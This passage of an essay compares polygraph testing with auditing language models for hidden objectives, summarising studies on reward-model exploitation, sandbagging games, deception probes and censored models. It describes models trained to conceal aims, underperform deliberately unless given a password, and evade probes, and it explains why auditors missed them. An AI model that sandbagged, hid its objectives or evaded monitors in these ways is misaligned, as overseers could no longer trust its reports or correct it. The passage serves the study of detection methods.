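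An auditor wants to know whether a model has a hidden aim at all, and can use many tools besides a lie detector. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to refuse to admit it. The model also exploited biases that its training had not covered. Cooney's team consider this some of the best evidence of a real hidden aim in this research.

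*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found its hidden objective. This is the most encouraging result for a secret that was there from the outset, and the researchers knew the answer independently of the audits because they had planted the objective. But the result is for the audits as a whole, and four attempts on one model are too few to estimate a detection rate.

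*AuditBench* provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which they do not confess to when asked. An automated investigator had more success with models that learned their behaviour from invented documents than with those that learned it from examples of the behaviour. An average detection rate therefore depends partly on which models the researchers chose to build.

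Unlike the earlier audit, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models that the auditors might wrongly accuse. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless they received a password. The password let the organisers prove the hidden ability without using any of the detectors. A second team, which knew none of this, had to find the sandbaggers.

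After 160 hours of work, the auditors had judged one model in five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger.

The probes had given Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but the auditors did not trust the scores, because harmless quirks of phrasing set the probes off in other models and the team had no good way to check what a high score meant. The probes' sensitivity was of little use once false positives had led the auditors to ignore high scores. Something similar reportedly happened with Aldrich Ames's polygraph charts.

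In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. They trained some on a single worked example of a task and looked for a suspicious jump in performance. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team's estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging went from 25 to 96 per cent. But they ran out of time to try the method on the task where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming, and their estimate for Oak fell from 93 to 49 per cent. In the end they classified two models in five correctly. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

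The exercise involved ten models, counting an easier trial game, and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate a false-negative rate. It is also unclear how much lying there was to detect, because the organisers thought their models probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging. But the auditors did clear a model that had concealed its abilities from the start, which is the kind of error that could undermine a safety case.

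### Whether a second test would help

An auditor can ask a model hundreds of questions. If a detector has an independent 31 per cent chance of catching each lie, only about 2 per cent of lying models would pass ten questions undetected. If it instead catches 31 per cent of lying models every time and never catches the rest, 69 per cent would pass. The main results of these experiments are averages that don't distinguish the two cases, and a single round of polygraph tests can't distinguish them either.

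The same mistakes may well recur. A model's internal settings stay the same from one test to the next, so asking it again is more like retesting one spy than testing a new one. Different probes can also share a weakness. In von Klinski's formatting test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked true answers as more deceptive than false ones, and the remaining probe gave reversed results elsewhere. An auditor who ran several of them as a cross-check could have got the same wrong answer from each.

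The sandbagging game offers a little evidence on repeated judgements. The auditors strongly suspected two of the harmless models in both phases. They missed Cedar in the first phase but caught it in the second, when they had a different kind of test. This suggests that a new method helps more than repeating the old one, though it is only one case.

Repeated misses would matter more for a model than for a spy, because a developer may run thousands of copies of a model with the same internal settings. If the detector missed an aim in one copy, it would probably miss it in the others.

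Researchers could fairly easily measure whether the detector's misses cluster by counting how many lies it missed on each model, instead of averaging over all of them. Cooney's team had 40 questions for each of four hidden behaviours, 78 about gender and 50 on mathematics.

### How far built models can stand in for real ones

Polygraph researchers have never been able to create a real spy, read the spy's thoughts or repeat an examination from the same starting point. Researchers can come close to all three with a language model. They can give it an aim, record the internal numbers behind every answer and rerun the test after changing one condition. Cooney's team did the last of these when they replaced a trained secret with an instruction.

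Another approach is to make the model more honest instead of catching its lies. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a varied set of models that stated things they believed to be false. The best techniques, which have no equivalent for an agency's staff, were prompts that encouraged honesty and further training on general examples that discouraged deception.

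However, a planted aim may not resemble one that arises by accident. Cooney's team trained its models on answers written under an instruction, so they may still resemble models that are following one. An accidental aim could emerge at any stage of training and leave different traces. The experiments may also be too easy for the detectors, since earlier research has shown that training can make a model evade a probe, and neither Cooney's models nor Taylor's had such training.

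One way around this is to study models that other people have trained to hide things for their own reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests probes on Chinese models trained to censor certain subjects. These are more natural examples than a model built for an experiment, but the censorship is still deliberate, and the researchers know which subjects to ask about. A developer looking for an aim that nobody planned would not know what to ask.
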